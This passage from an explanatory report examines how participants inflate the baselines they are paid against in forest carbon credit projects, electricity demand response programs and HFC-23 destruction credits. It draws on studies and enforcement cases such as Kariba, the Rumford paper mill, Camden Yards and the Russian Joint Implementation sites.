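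Some forecasts were too high because of the formula used to make them. VM0009 fitted an S-shaped curve to past clearing. The early part of such a curve rises faster and faster, so a developer starting a project at that point would forecast a steep increase in clearing over the first few years. West, Bomfim and Haya also found that the formula could make forecast clearing jump in the year the project began.

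But the share assigned to forecasting also includes events that no developer's model predicted. Brazil's government cracked down on Amazon deforestation after 2004, and clearing fell sharply until 2012. Projects whose baselines relied on the earlier years earned credits for a decline that the government had caused. Such events can also work against developers, since a baseline based on years with little clearing is too low if fires or land grabs suddenly increase.

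National policy can't be the whole explanation, because developers' baselines were also far too high in the six countries in West's 2023 study, which had no comparable fall in clearing after their projects began. The other possible causes that West and colleagues list are poor forecasting, ten-year baselines that nobody updated, and deliberate inflation.

Some projects also did less than they had planned. The Suruí project, in an indigenous territory in Brazil, could not keep out illegal loggers and miners. It was the only one of the 12 Brazilian projects whose baseline was lower than the clearing in its synthetic control. Other projects claimed credits retroactively for years before their certification. Developers may have invested in protection during those years in the hope of selling credits later, but they had no carbon revenue to spend on it.

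### Did developers inflate baselines on purpose?

Developers had a motive and an opportunity to choose high baselines. West, Bomfim and Haya constructed 28 alternative baselines, of which 23 were lower than the official ones. Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects could have produced a more credible estimate by using another approved method or different settings. They cite earlier evidence that developers tended to select the methods that produced higher figures.

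This pattern is what one would expect if developers chose their baselines to get the best result, but it is weaker evidence about any particular developer. Someone who sincerely believes that a forest is in danger will look for a reference region where the same threat has already led to clearing, and will find a forecast of rapid deforestation plausible. Conservation projects of all kinds also tend to be on remote land that few people want to clear, so a nearby reference region overpredicts deforestation even if nobody intended it. The evaluations compare satellite data with published project documents, and contain no internal records showing that a developer knew its baseline was wrong.

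The Kariba project in Zimbabwe shows how hard it is to infer intent from a large excess of credits. Verra suspended the project in October 2023 after an article in The New Yorker. Verra's review found that clearing in the reference area was significantly lower than the developer had forecast. Of the 26.8 million credits it had issued, Verra calculated that 15.2 million were excess, according to NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*. NewsDay also reports that the developers had followed Verra's rules and that the project had passed verification five times.

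Auditors later reviewed their own work and found no evidence that the project had broken Verra's rules, according to *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) by South Pole, a broker that helped sell the credits. The auditors had looked at trophy hunting, the sharing of benefits with local people, and finances, so their findings don't show whether the developer did anything wrong with the forecast.

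Verra's rules included a way to correct an honest mistake. When the developer reassessed its baseline, Verra would have reduced the project's later credits to make up for the earlier excess. This only works if the developer stays in the program, and this one withdrew from Verra's registry, so there were no later credits to reduce. By then, buyers had used 10.3 million of the excess credits to make environmental claims, according to CarbonPlan's *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*.

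### Could the independent studies be wrong?

In a 2023 review, Verra called West's two studies "patently unreliable". It objected mainly that their controls were based on simple physical features, such as slope and distance to towns, and didn't account for local threats. Suppose developers tend to choose forests where ranchers are about to move in. Satellite images don't show the ranchers' plans, so a control that looks identical in the images may have a much lower risk of being cleared. The study would then underestimate how much clearing the project prevented.

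In May 2026, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues tested this objection in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, using an idea from the debate over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that, because smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, such a trait could explain the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers.

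The researchers had developers' claims for 23 projects, which totalled 3.9 times the independent estimate. All but five of the projects had over-claimed. The researchers then calculated how many claims would still be excessive if the estimate had missed a hidden threat to the forests. They compared the strength of this threat with that of accessibility, the measured factor most strongly related to where projects were located and how much clearing took place. A hidden threat as strong as accessibility would still leave 13 projects with excessive claims, one twice as strong would leave eight, and one three times as strong would leave six.

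This is a convincing answer for the worst cases. It is less convincing for the others, because a hidden threat twice as strong as accessibility could explain most of them. But nobody has identified a threat that strong, and projects have generally favoured remote places over threatened ones. The study could also include only some of the projects active at the time, and errors in its statistical models could still bias the results.

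Verra also objected that West's controls combined too few areas, often from distant parts of a country, and that some faced no serious threat. This objection has some merit, especially for individual projects, and West and colleagues discarded five sites from their 2023 study because the matches were poor. But they also compared operating projects with places that would become projects later, and found no significant difference in clearing. That result is harder to dismiss, because developers had selected both groups and both should have faced similar threats.

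A third complaint was that global satellite datasets might miss small clearings that a developer's custom map would catch, which would make the controls seem to lose less forest than they did. Swinfield and colleagues checked this inside 36 projects. The European Union's global dataset showed more clearing than the developers reported, with a median loss of 0.26 percent a year compared with 0.17 percent. The researchers could not repeat the check in the reference regions, because developers rarely reported clearing there.

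Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, argued that calculation errors had biased West's 2023 study and that its 24 projects were too few to condemn more than 100. One co-author belonged to a Verra advisory group. Tang's later study covered twice as many projects as West's, and its results were better for the industry, but about seven in eight tradable credits still lacked support.

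One of Verra's criticisms changes a headline figure. Verra complained that The Guardian had compared researchers' estimates with the credits developers predicted, when Verra issues credits only after a project reports its results. The 89 million credits in West's 2023 study are also predictions. Verra had issued 62 million credits to the same projects by November 2021. The 5.5 million real credits are about 9 percent of those issued, compared with 6 percent of those predicted.

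### Taking the forecast away from the developer

Verra's replacement method, VM0048, released in November 2023, no longer lets developers choose a reference region or make their own deforestation forecasts. Independent data providers use past losses to estimate how much forest a whole country or state will lose, then use a risk map to divide that amount among all its forests. Calyx Global's *VM0048/REDD analysis pt. 2* (2023) compares the regional total to a pie, because allocating more of it to one project leaves less for the others.

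The 100,000-hectare forest in the earlier example lies in a state with 10 million hectares of forest. The data provider expects the state to lose 50,000 hectares a year. If every forest faced the same risk, the project's share would be 500 hectares. But on the map, this remote forest has only 70 percent of the average risk, so its baseline is 350 hectares. The project loses 300 hectares, as before, and earns 25,000 credits for the 50-hectare difference. Under the old rules, the developer could have claimed 200,000 credits by choosing the roadside region.

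Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure the clearing inside their own projects, as Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) explains. The risk maps can also omit how people use the land, so a well-guarded reserve near a farming frontier may get the same risk rating as the unprotected forest next to it. A forecast based on past averages will still be too high wherever clearing has begun to fall.

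Calyx Global, which sells ratings of carbon credits, expects 15 established Brazilian projects to receive about 40 percent fewer credits on average under the new maps. That cut may not be enough, because a project that claimed four times the avoided deforestation it achieved would still claim 2.4 times what it achieved after losing 40 percent of its credits. This comparison is rough, since the Brazilian projects may have exaggerated less than that.

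The change has been slow. Verra postponed the final maps in May 2025 (Fastmarkets, *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines and tight liquidity provides further support*) and released the first two, for Brazilian states, the following month. By April 2026 it had final maps for Peru and five Brazilian states but had not issued any credits under the method. It later added Colombia, Cambodia and a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo (Verra, *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*). Sparse dryland forests are harder to map, and Verra does not expect even provisional maps for Kenya and Zambia until early 2027.

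The delay has also let developers choose when to switch baselines. All 97 existing projects of this type must move to VM0048, but only at the first verification they request after their region's final map has been available for six months. Developers who file before then can use their old baselines for one more round, and Calyx Global reports that several have done so. Of five Peruvian projects seeking verification in April, only three were going to use the new maps, and none of the four projects in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia was likely to. Some developers may have filed early only because they needed the money.

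### When the seller is a government

A government can also sell reductions for its entire territory, measured against a baseline called a national reference level. One advantage is that the government, rather than private projects, gets credit for reductions from its own crackdown on illegal logging. Another is that the total includes clearing that moves from one forest to another within the country.

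But the government may want a high baseline as much as any developer does, and it often has more influence over the outcome. A country might have cleared an average of 100,000 hectares a year over the past decade but only 60,000 a year recently. Its negotiators will favour the ten-year average, and they may ask for a higher baseline still because a planned highway will open up new forest. If the buyer accepts 100,000 as the baseline and clearing stays at 60,000, the buyer pays for 40,000 hectares a year that were not in danger.

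A buyer who insists on 60,000 pays the country nothing for the progress it has already made, so the country may refuse the deal. Millard-Ball's transport scenarios involve the same tradeoff. The buyer may also not push very hard if it wants to announce a large number of tonnes. An independent estimate would help but would still leave much room for dispute. Swinfield and colleagues cite research showing that clearing in regions without a program has differed from forecasts by as much as 100 percent.

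A government can also choose when to join. It knows its own enforcement plans and road projects, so it may enrol just as it expects clearing to fall. Swinfield and colleagues warn of a more harmful possibility, that people who expect a program may clear more forest before it starts. If those years count toward the reference level, the extra clearing would raise the baseline, and the country could then earn credits just by returning to its usual rate of clearing.

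## How do electricity customers raise the baseline they are paid against, and how often?

Most demand response programs calculate a customer's baseline from its own recent meter readings, so a customer that uses more power on ordinary days raises the baseline its later payments depend on. The customer can do this within two weeks, while a government that clears extra forest during its reference years may wait a long time to profit from stopping.

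### The usual baseline

The operator usually sets a customer's baseline by averaging its use at the same hour over the last few days without a paid event. Leaving out event days protects honest customers, because otherwise each cut would lower the average and shrink the payment for the next one. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday rules at three American grid operators. The last column below shows how much extra electricity a customer must use, across all the days included in the average, to raise its baseline by one kilowatt-hour.

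| Grid operator | Days in the average | Extra use needed |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | Highest 4 of the last 5 | 4 kWh |
| New York | Highest 5 of the last 10 | 5 kWh |
| California | All of the last 10 | 10 kWh |

Events tend to fall on hot days, when customers would have used more power than usual, so an average of all recent days is often too low. Averaging only the days with the highest use helps correct this, but it also makes gaming easier, because a customer in New York can raise its baseline with five days of extra use, while one in California would need ten.

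Some programs also adjust the average based on the customer's use just before the event. Suppose the factory from the first example averages 200 kilowatt-hours between four and five o'clock, but today it has been running 10 percent above its usual level since noon. The operator may then raise the baseline to 220. This makes the estimate more accurate on hot days, but the customer may already know by then that an event is coming.

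Programs that use historical averages as baselines can overpay customers who have done nothing to influence those averages. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) gives the example of a customer who happens to be on vacation during an event and is paid for a reduction that caused no hardship.

### When wasting electricity pays

Suppose the baseline is the average of the last N ordinary days, and the operator pays a price p for each kilowatt-hour below it. If the customer uses one extra kilowatt-hour on one of those days, its baseline rises by 1/N. If K paid events take place while that day is still in the average, the extra unit earns

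p × K/N

The customer can throw the electricity away and still make a profit if this is more than the retail price.

With a baseline averaged over ten days, five events, a payment of $1.00 per kilowatt-hour and a retail price of $0.20, each wasted kilowatt-hour costs the factory 20 cents and earns it 50. If the factory runs idle machines that use 20 kilowatt-hours on each of the ten days, it spends $40 and raises its baseline from 200 to 220 kilowatt-hours. Over the five events it collects an extra $100, for a profit of $60 on top of whatever it earns from real cuts. With two events it would break even, and with one it would lose $20.

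This calculation overstates how hard gaming is because it assumes that the extra electricity is worthless to the customer. A shop that sets its air conditioning a degree lower benefits from the cooler air. The extra cooling was not worth 20 cents to the shop, but it may have been worth 18, in which case even a small rise in future payments would justify buying it. Wang and Tang prove that a customer who maximizes its expected payoff will use at least as much as normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on event days. A 2022 journal article, *Modeling and Analysis of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, reports the same pattern.

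Wang and Tang also simulated a household, using one apartment's meter data for 93 weekdays in its seasons of highest use. Events occurred on about 30 percent of days, and the payment equalled the retail price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under a plain average, a wasted kilowatt-hour would have earned back only 4 or 5 cents, but the simulated household still inflated its baseline because it got some value from the extra power. When Wang and Tang halved the payment to 6 cents and counted all seven days in the average, the inflation almost disappeared.

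### When nobody knows the event dates

The factory can't know in advance that there will be five events. Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, handle this by replacing K with the expected number of future events whose baselines will include today's use. If every day has the same probability q of being an event day, and the season has a long way to run, the expected gain from one extra unit works out as

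p × q/(1 − q)

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the window. If the operator doubles the window from 10 days to 20, the extra unit has half as much effect on each baseline but affects twice as many events, because it stays in the average for twice as long. Simulation results are roughly consistent with this. Wang and Tang found almost the same amount of inflation with windows of three to seven days, as long as every day in the window counted. Ellman and Xiao found that shorter windows generally led to more inflation, but not consistently. Both teams found more inflation when the operator counted only the half of the days with the highest electricity use.

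Ellman and Xiao modelled a program in which Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, pays $3 per kilowatt-hour and tells customers to expect about three events in a summer season of roughly 150 days. The chance of an event on any given day is therefore 2 percent, so if the baseline is a plain average of past use, an extra kilowatt-hour earns an expected 6 cents or so. That would not justify buying electricity at 20 cents and wasting it. But a customer with a battery can charge it during the program's hours and use the electricity in the building later, at a cost of about 2 cents for the energy lost.

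The simulated customer could raise or lower its use by one kilowatt-hour with the battery and by another with its appliances. Ellman and Xiao's *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, an earlier version of the study, gives the results for the season.

| Customer | True reduction | Apparent reduction | Utility's cost per kWh truly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot raise its baseline | 6.0 kWh | 6.0 kWh | $3.0 |
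| Can raise it; every day equally likely to be an event | 6.0 kWh | 9.0 kWh | $4.5 |
| Can raise it; knows of two days with a 50% chance of an event | 6.0 kWh | 10.1 kWh | $5.1 |

In the last case, the customer has a good idea of when events will come, so it is worthwhile to run appliances unnecessarily in the days beforehand. Real customers can often guess this too, because utilities call events when demand is high, and demand follows the weather. Even with temperature forecasts that were typically off by five degrees, the simulated customer got 90 percent of the benefit it would have had with perfect forecasts.

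A penalty for exceeding the baseline can encourage gaming, depending on the customer. Ellman and Xiao looked at a customer whose use varied so much that on some event days it could not get below its baseline. Without a penalty, it had no reason to cut its use on those days. A penalty gave it a reason to cut its use on every event day, but also a reason to inflate its baseline, since a higher baseline reduced what it might owe. For a customer with an efficient battery, the penalty lowered the utility's cost per kilowatt-hour truly cut from $5.2 to $4.4. For one with a less efficient battery, the cost rose from $3.0 to $4.4 because this customer had not found inflating its baseline worthwhile before, though the true reduction also doubled, from 2.9 to 6.0 kilowatt-hours.

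### Batteries that do it automatically

Raising a baseline used to take some effort, such as resetting thermostats or running machines. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulates a Honolulu home with solar panels and two large batteries, where this task is left to a controller that simply minimizes the household's costs. The program could call events between five and nine o'clock on up to 104 evenings a year, and set the baseline from earlier evenings without an event.

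Without the program, the home drew about 0.1 kilowatts from the grid on an average evening because the batteries covered almost everything, so it had almost nothing to cut. When the program paid $2 per kilowatt per month, the controller let the home draw 1.1 kilowatts on the evenings that set the baseline and sent 0.4 kilowatts back to the grid during events. The apparent reduction was 1.5 kilowatts, of which only 0.5 was real. Over the year, the inflated baseline accounted for 66 percent of the apparent reduction, and at $10 per kilowatt it accounted for 73 percent.

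This home did cut its demand during events. But the extra demand on baseline evenings was about twice as large as the true cut, and the utility would have had to supply it in the same hours the program was meant to relieve.

These figures are not an estimate for batteries in general, because they come from one simulated home with unusually large batteries, and the share due to baseline inflation varied from 3 percent in January to 94 percent in October at the lower payment. The more important finding is that the battery controller can inflate the baseline just by minimizing the bill, without anyone deciding to cheat. Ellman and Xiao point out that owners of such batteries may therefore be inflating their baselines without knowing it.

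### The Rumford paper mill

In the Rumford case, people discussed a plan in meetings and wrote it down. The paper mill in Rumford, Maine, used about 95 megawatts when fully running, and normally got almost all of it from its own 110-megawatt generator. In mid-2007 Richard Silkman, managing partner of the consulting firm Competitive Energy Services, suggested that the mill join a demand response program run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator. FERC's 2013 settlement with the mill describes what happened next.

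The program measured only the electricity a participant took from the grid. This should have been a problem for Rumford, which took very little and so had little to cut. Silkman's firm wrote a paper arguing that such "zero baseline facilities" could take part and receive full compensation.

The operator calculated a new participant's first baseline from its grid use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days, which for Rumford ran from July 24 to July 30. Each day, managers told plant staff to turn the generator down during program hours, and the mill bought the missing power from the grid. Its purchases jumped to between 30 and 45 megawatts just before 7 a.m. and fell to between 5 and 10 megawatts just after 6 p.m. The mill's machines used no more electricity than usual. Rumford expected to spend $120,000 on the extra purchases and earn it back within a week.

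After the five days, the mill returned its generator to its usual output. Its grid purchases fell to their normal level, and the operator counted the drop as a reduction.

ISO New England updated the baseline with new meter readings but left out any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to reduce. Rumford and its consultant offered a reduction every working day, almost always at the lowest price the rules allowed, $50 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale prices were nearly always higher than that, so ISO New England accepted nearly every offer. Almost no normal days entered the average, so the baseline stayed where the mill had set it in July. A couple of weeks of normal operation would otherwise have brought it down.

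This went on from July 31, 2007, until early February 2008. The operator paid $3,336,964.63. About $2.84 million went to Rumford, $167,000 to the consultant's firm, and the rest to the company that had enrolled the mill. The mill never reduced its consumption or increased its generation in response to the program.

The incentive formula helps explain why the plan was so profitable. The period had roughly 130 working days and the window was five days long, so K/N was about 26. Each dollar of extra electricity could therefore bring in about $26 if the operator paid roughly what the mill had spent per unit. The actual payments came to 28 times the expected cost. Ordinary programs with a handful of events each summer offer a much smaller return. Rumford's return depended on a rule that let a participant create a paid event every day and still keep its old baseline.

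Rumford admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to a violation. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the mill had knowingly misrepresented its normal load. However, its senior managers had repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm, whom FERC pursued separately, had told them it was. Rumford agreed to a $10 million penalty and to give up its $2.84 million in revenue. Because Rumford was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted $3.04 million to settle both.

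Chen and Kleit (2016) report in *Money for Nothing* that New England's grid operator found several participants turning down their generators on the days that set their baselines. FERC brought a case similar to Rumford's against another mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, and assessed a civil penalty against it in 2013.

### Choosing which days count

A customer whose power use varies can keep its baseline high without using extra power if it can choose when to offer reductions. Chen and Kleit describe a hypothetical shipyard that uses 100 megawatts on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 the rest of the week, when it assembles ships. It offers a 40-megawatt reduction every Wednesday, Thursday and Friday at a low price. The operator accepts, and so excludes those days from the average that sets the baseline. Only the steelmaking days remain, so the baseline stays at 100 and the shipyard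 is paid for a 40-megawatt reduction it would have made anyway.

New England's grid operator did not limit how far back it would look for ordinary days to set a baseline. A participant could set its baseline on a few hot summer days, offer reductions on nearly every other day, and keep the summer baseline into the winter. PJM looked back no more than 45 days, which limited this strategy but didn't prevent a weekly version like the shipyard's.

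It is often hard to tell whether a participant like this is gaming. The shipyard example is blatant because the difference is so large and regular. A business that tends to offer reductions on days it expects to be quiet may think it is using the program as intended, and the operator can't easily tell its quiet days from its real cuts.

### The lights at Camden Yards

On September 24, 2010, PJM declared a power emergency in the Baltimore area, to begin two hours later. Witnesses then saw the lights come on at Camden Yards, the Orioles' baseball stadium, although the team had no game that day. The witnesses told PJM, which referred the matter to FERC.

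The Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the stadium, had promised to cut its grid use during emergencies. It took part through Enerwise, an aggregator. In 2009 Enerwise mostly measured its customers' reductions with a "same day" method, which compared a customer's use during an event with its use in the hours around it. An extra megawatt of lighting for two hours beforehand could therefore raise the baseline by about a megawatt for the whole event, which might last six hours. The stadium already knew an event was coming, whereas a customer inflating a ten-day average has to guess. The extra demand also came when the grid was about to run short.

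Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before events. PJM had just introduced a test for participants and a penalty for aggregators that fell short. Before the test that August, the staff turned on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then shut them down 15 minutes before the test began. They testified that they also raised the stadium's electricity use before each of the three emergencies in 2010.

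FERC's enforcement staff concluded that Enerwise had told the authority to increase its load to make its reductions look larger than they were. But the 2013 settlement does not show that anyone made money from the lights. In the 2009 test, Enerwise exceeded its commitment for the area by more than the load that the lights and other equipment had added. In 2010, PJM noticed the unusual readings before it settled the accounts and refused to let Enerwise use the same-day method for the stadium. By another method, the authority still met its promised reduction of 4.3 megawatts.

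Enerwise agreed to give up $20,726 in profits over a problem separate from the load increases. It had counted on two backup generators that could not reliably run at the same time, and it sent an engineer to bypass a sensor so that they could during the test. It also agreed to a $780,000 penalty for both the generators and the load increases. Enerwise accepted the stated facts without admitting or denying a violation. Those facts include the stadium staff's testimony about what Enerwise had told them, which is weaker evidence than an admission by Enerwise. The authority was not a party to the settlement.

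### How often does this happen?

The Rumford and Camden Yards cases prove that baseline inflation happens, but they are little evidence of how common it is. Investigators are most likely to find the cases that look strangest, and these two were easy to see. Rumford's grid purchases rose and fell with the program's hours, and anyone in downtown Baltimore could see the stadium lights. A factory that ran its machines a little longer on ordinary days to raise its baseline would look like a factory with more orders. Ten detected cases could mean that ten customers cheated and all were caught, or that a thousand cheated and 1 percent were caught.

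Chen and Kleit studied all 71 participants whose offers PJM accepted in the Philadelphia area between January 2010 and August 2011, including colleges, hospitals and businesses. The average baseline rose by 15 percent over the period, while the area's peak demand rose by only 1 or 2 percent. Participants with more hours of experience in the program also had higher baselines.

Chen and Kleit then looked at days when the weather had just turned milder. On such a day, a participant's baseline still reflects the hotter days before it, so the participant can claim a reduction without making one. But wholesale prices tend to be low on these days, so a participant who was really responding to prices would have preferred to offer a cut during the heat. New participants tended to stay out on these days. After about 500 hours in the program, which could take as little as three months, they became more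 likely to take part. Chen and Kleit concluded that participants were learning to exploit the baseline.

The 15 percent rise is weaker evidence than it appears because many small participants left during the first winter, which alone would raise the average baseline. When Chen and Kleit compared each participant with its own earlier record, the link between experience and baselines was only about a tenth as strong. An extra thousand hours of experience went with a baseline about 0.9 megawatts higher, or roughly 8 percent of the average. Even this increase may have innocent causes, such as a growing business.

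The behaviour on milder days is more convincing, because it is hard to explain as a response to prices. But it shows participants choosing favourable days, which they can do without using extra power to raise their baselines. Chen and Kleit had no data on participants' power use outside the hours when they were providing reductions, so they could not check for overuse directly. The incentives were also smaller then, because PJM subtracted part of the retail rate from its payments. It stopped in April 2012, after FERC ordered grid operators to pay the full wholesale price.

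A randomized trial can provide the missing comparison. If researchers choose by lottery which households are offered rebates, the two groups should use about the same amount of electricity on ordinary days. If the households offered rebates use more, they are probably raising their baselines. The economist Frank Wolak studied a rebate experiment of this kind in Anaheim, California, which Ellman and Xiao cite as real-world evidence that customers may manipulate baselines. This design is better than Chen and Kleit's data or the enforcement cases for showing that rebates can cause overuse. But it can't show how many factories or aggregators raise their baselines, since they face different payments and have much more at stake than a household.

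### The dispute in California

In March 2025, while California's main grid operator, CAISO, was considering changes to its demand response rules, its internal watchdog, the Department of Market Monitoring, warned against adding more baseline methods. The department argued in *Comments on Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration* (2025) that participants used very few of the existing methods, and that new ones could bring errors, miscalculations and "potential strategic gaming".

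The California Efficiency + Demand Management Council, an industry group, and Leapfrog Power, a demand response company, objected in *Comments on 5/13 call* (2025). They called the monitor's concern "a solution looking for a problem" and said the monitor had offered no evidence of added costs or less accurate baselines. They wanted methods better suited to batteries and electric cars. A battery that responds to events almost every day leaves few ordinary days to average, so the usual baseline may be inaccurate even if its owner is honest.

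The monitor had a reasonable point, since participants can pick whichever method favours them, and by its count CAISO already offered more than 50. But the number of methods matters less if almost everyone uses the same few. According to the Council and Leapfrog, most participants used a baseline calculated from either all of the last ten ordinary days or the highest five of them.

Neither side estimated how much participants were inflating their baselines. In its *Comments on Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration Working Group* (November 2025), CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring repeated its warning about gaming but also wrote that methods based on recent days appeared robust for most participants. That is some reassurance about accuracy, but it doesn't rule out inflation, because a customer that uses extra power every ordinary afternoon has a baseline that closely matches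 its meter readings.

To detect that customer, someone would have to compare its ordinary days with those of similar customers outside the program. The monitor favours baselines built on such comparisons. When asked why so few companies use them, the Council and Leapfrog said that independent providers have no access to the other customers' data.

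## Have payments for destroying waste gases led factories to make more of them?

The paper mill in Maine needed only five days of extra purchases to set its baseline, but a chemical plant that earns credits for each tonne of waste gas it destroys has a reason to keep making extra gas for as long as the credits last. At two Russian sites, recorded waste gas jumped when the rules let the operators claim credits for more of it. In developing countries, where the rules limited how much gas a plant could claim credits for, the evidence that plants made extra gas is weaker. The payments there also kept a great deal of gas out of the atmosphere.

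### A by-product worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Making it also yields HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas with few uses. A plant typically produces between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, a ratio called the waste rate. Operators can lower the waste rate by adjusting the process, which also gives them more refrigerant, but they can't bring it to zero. They usually vent the remaining HFC-23 unless a law or a payment gives them a reason to burn it.

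Under the accounting rules of the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying it earned 11,700 credits. In *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, disputes the World Bank's defence of these credits. It gives prices for a plant with a waste rate of 2.88 percent, which means the plant makes 34.7 tonnes of refrigerant for each tonne of HFC-23.

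| For each tonne of HFC-23 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale of 11,700 credits at €8 | €93,600 |
| Sale of the refrigerant at €1,626 a tonne | €56,422 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | about €2,000 |

Chinese plants made more from credits than from refrigerant after tax and raw materials. China took 65 percent of the credit revenue in tax, which left the plant about €33,000. Raw materials used up most of the refrigerant revenue, leaving about €21,000. The World Bank had said that credits did not bring in more than the refrigerant, which was true for Chinese plants if after-tax credit revenue is compared with gross refrigerant sales. In India, Gujarat Fluorochemicals reported about $187 million from credits and $15.5 million from refrigerant in the 2012 financial year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024).

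### When an extra tonne pays

Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and could run at a waste rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, it would produce and burn 150 tonnes of HFC-23 and earn about 1.8 million credits. If the operator lets the waste rate rise to 3 percent, the plant produces and burns 300 tonnes and earns 3.5 million credits. The extra credits are worth €14 million before tax.

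The incinerator destroys the gas in both cases, so the plant itself does no more damage to the climate. But the extra credits do harm because their buyers can emit another 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in return for the destruction of gas that the plant did not need to make.

Harm creation is profitable when

payment for removal > cost of making the harm + cost of removing it + any charge for making it

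Even if the plant lost two tonnes of refrigerant for each extra tonne of HFC-23, making and burning that extra tonne would cost only about €5,250. The payment was about 18 times that. The operator also controlled how much HFC-23 the plant made, since it could change both the waste rate and the plant's output, and no one charged it for producing more waste. The factory with the unwanted heater in the electricity example had the same kind of control, but it had to buy power every afternoon to be paid on a few event days.

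### Limits in the original rules

The regulators of the CDM, which issued these credits in developing countries, discussed this danger early on. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* describes three limits they set from the third version of their method onward. A plant could claim credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The creditable waste rate was the lower of 3 percent and the plant's lowest annual rate in those years. The plant also had to have operated for at least three years in that period, so nobody could build a new factory to collect credits.

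Plants received the full payment for each tonne of waste gas they destroyed up to a limit, and nothing for any tonne beyond it. An operator that would have cut its waste rate to 1.5 percent could therefore earn more by staying at 2.5 percent, if that was its limit. Similarly, an operator whose customers wanted only 7,000 tonnes of refrigerant had a reason to make 10,000.

Plants also had time to inflate their baselines, because the program became public in 2003 but output in 2004 still counted. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites evidence from the law professor Michael Wara that plants increased their HFC-23 during the baseline years. The output limit was easier to inflate than the waste limit. One unusually busy year could raise the output limit, which was based on the maximum, but the waste limit was based on the minimum and would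 rise only if the rate was high every year.

### What the plants did when credits ran out

Some plants reached their output limit before the crediting year ended and could earn no more credits that year, whatever their waste rate. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in such periods. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch to change the rules, gives similar evidence plant by plant, using 163 monitoring reports.

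The Changshu Haike plant in China could earn credits for waste gas up to a rate of 1.64 percent. During five months without credits, from December 2008 to April 2009, its waste rate averaged 1.1 percent. When credits became available again, the rate went back above the limit. If the plant could have run at 1.1 percent all year, about a third of its credits paid for gas it did not have to make. The Quimobásicos plant in Mexico also ran at a much lower rate in a period without credits.

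These comparisons are useful because each plant serves as its own control, with the same equipment but a different incentive. But they cover only two plants, and the CDM panel pointed out that waste rates also vary with how hard a plant is running and with the type and age of its catalyst. Haike's refrigerant output was normal during those five months, so a change in output doesn't explain the drop. A fresh catalyst might, although it would be a coincidence for both plants to get one just as their credits ran out.

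Eleven plants also ran at or just above their creditable waste rates, although most plants' rates had varied much more before the program. One of them, the Changshu 3F plant, had a limit of 2.88 percent and had predicted it would exceed this and destroy the surplus without payment. It then ran at 2.89 or 2.90 percent every year from 2007 to 2010, so the operator could evidently control the rate closely. In this case the limit may have reduced waste, since gas above it cost money to burn and earned nothing.

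The evidence on refrigerant output is weaker. Twelve plants stopped production when they reached their output limits, while two stayed below their limits and six exceeded them. The World Bank argued that the plants that stopped were close to full capacity. This is plausible for some, because each plant's limit was its own highest annual output. It is less convincing for the Chenguang plant in China, which made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. Still, an operator might schedule annual maintenance for weeks when it can't earn credits, which would change when it made the refrigerant but not how much.

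### Russia removes the limits

Joint Implementation was a separate Kyoto program for countries that had their own emissions targets. Two Russian sites, at Kirovo-Chepetsk and Perm, earned credits under it for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). The rules counted SF6, an insulating gas, as 23,900 times as warming as carbon dioxide. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report that waste gas rose well above historical levels at all four of the sites' production plants.

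Two of the three projects at these sites began with the CDM's limits but dropped them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. Output of both waste gases rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. The increase came mostly from higher waste rates, so growing demand for the products can't explain it. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the sites received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued for periods without the limits.

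Waste jumped in the same quarter as the rule change, which is strong evidence that the payments caused the increase. The comparison with the CDM also suggests that the limits had helped somewhat. Plants still subject to the limits mostly stayed near their historical rates, while one Russian facility's waste rate rose from around 1 percent to more than 4 percent.

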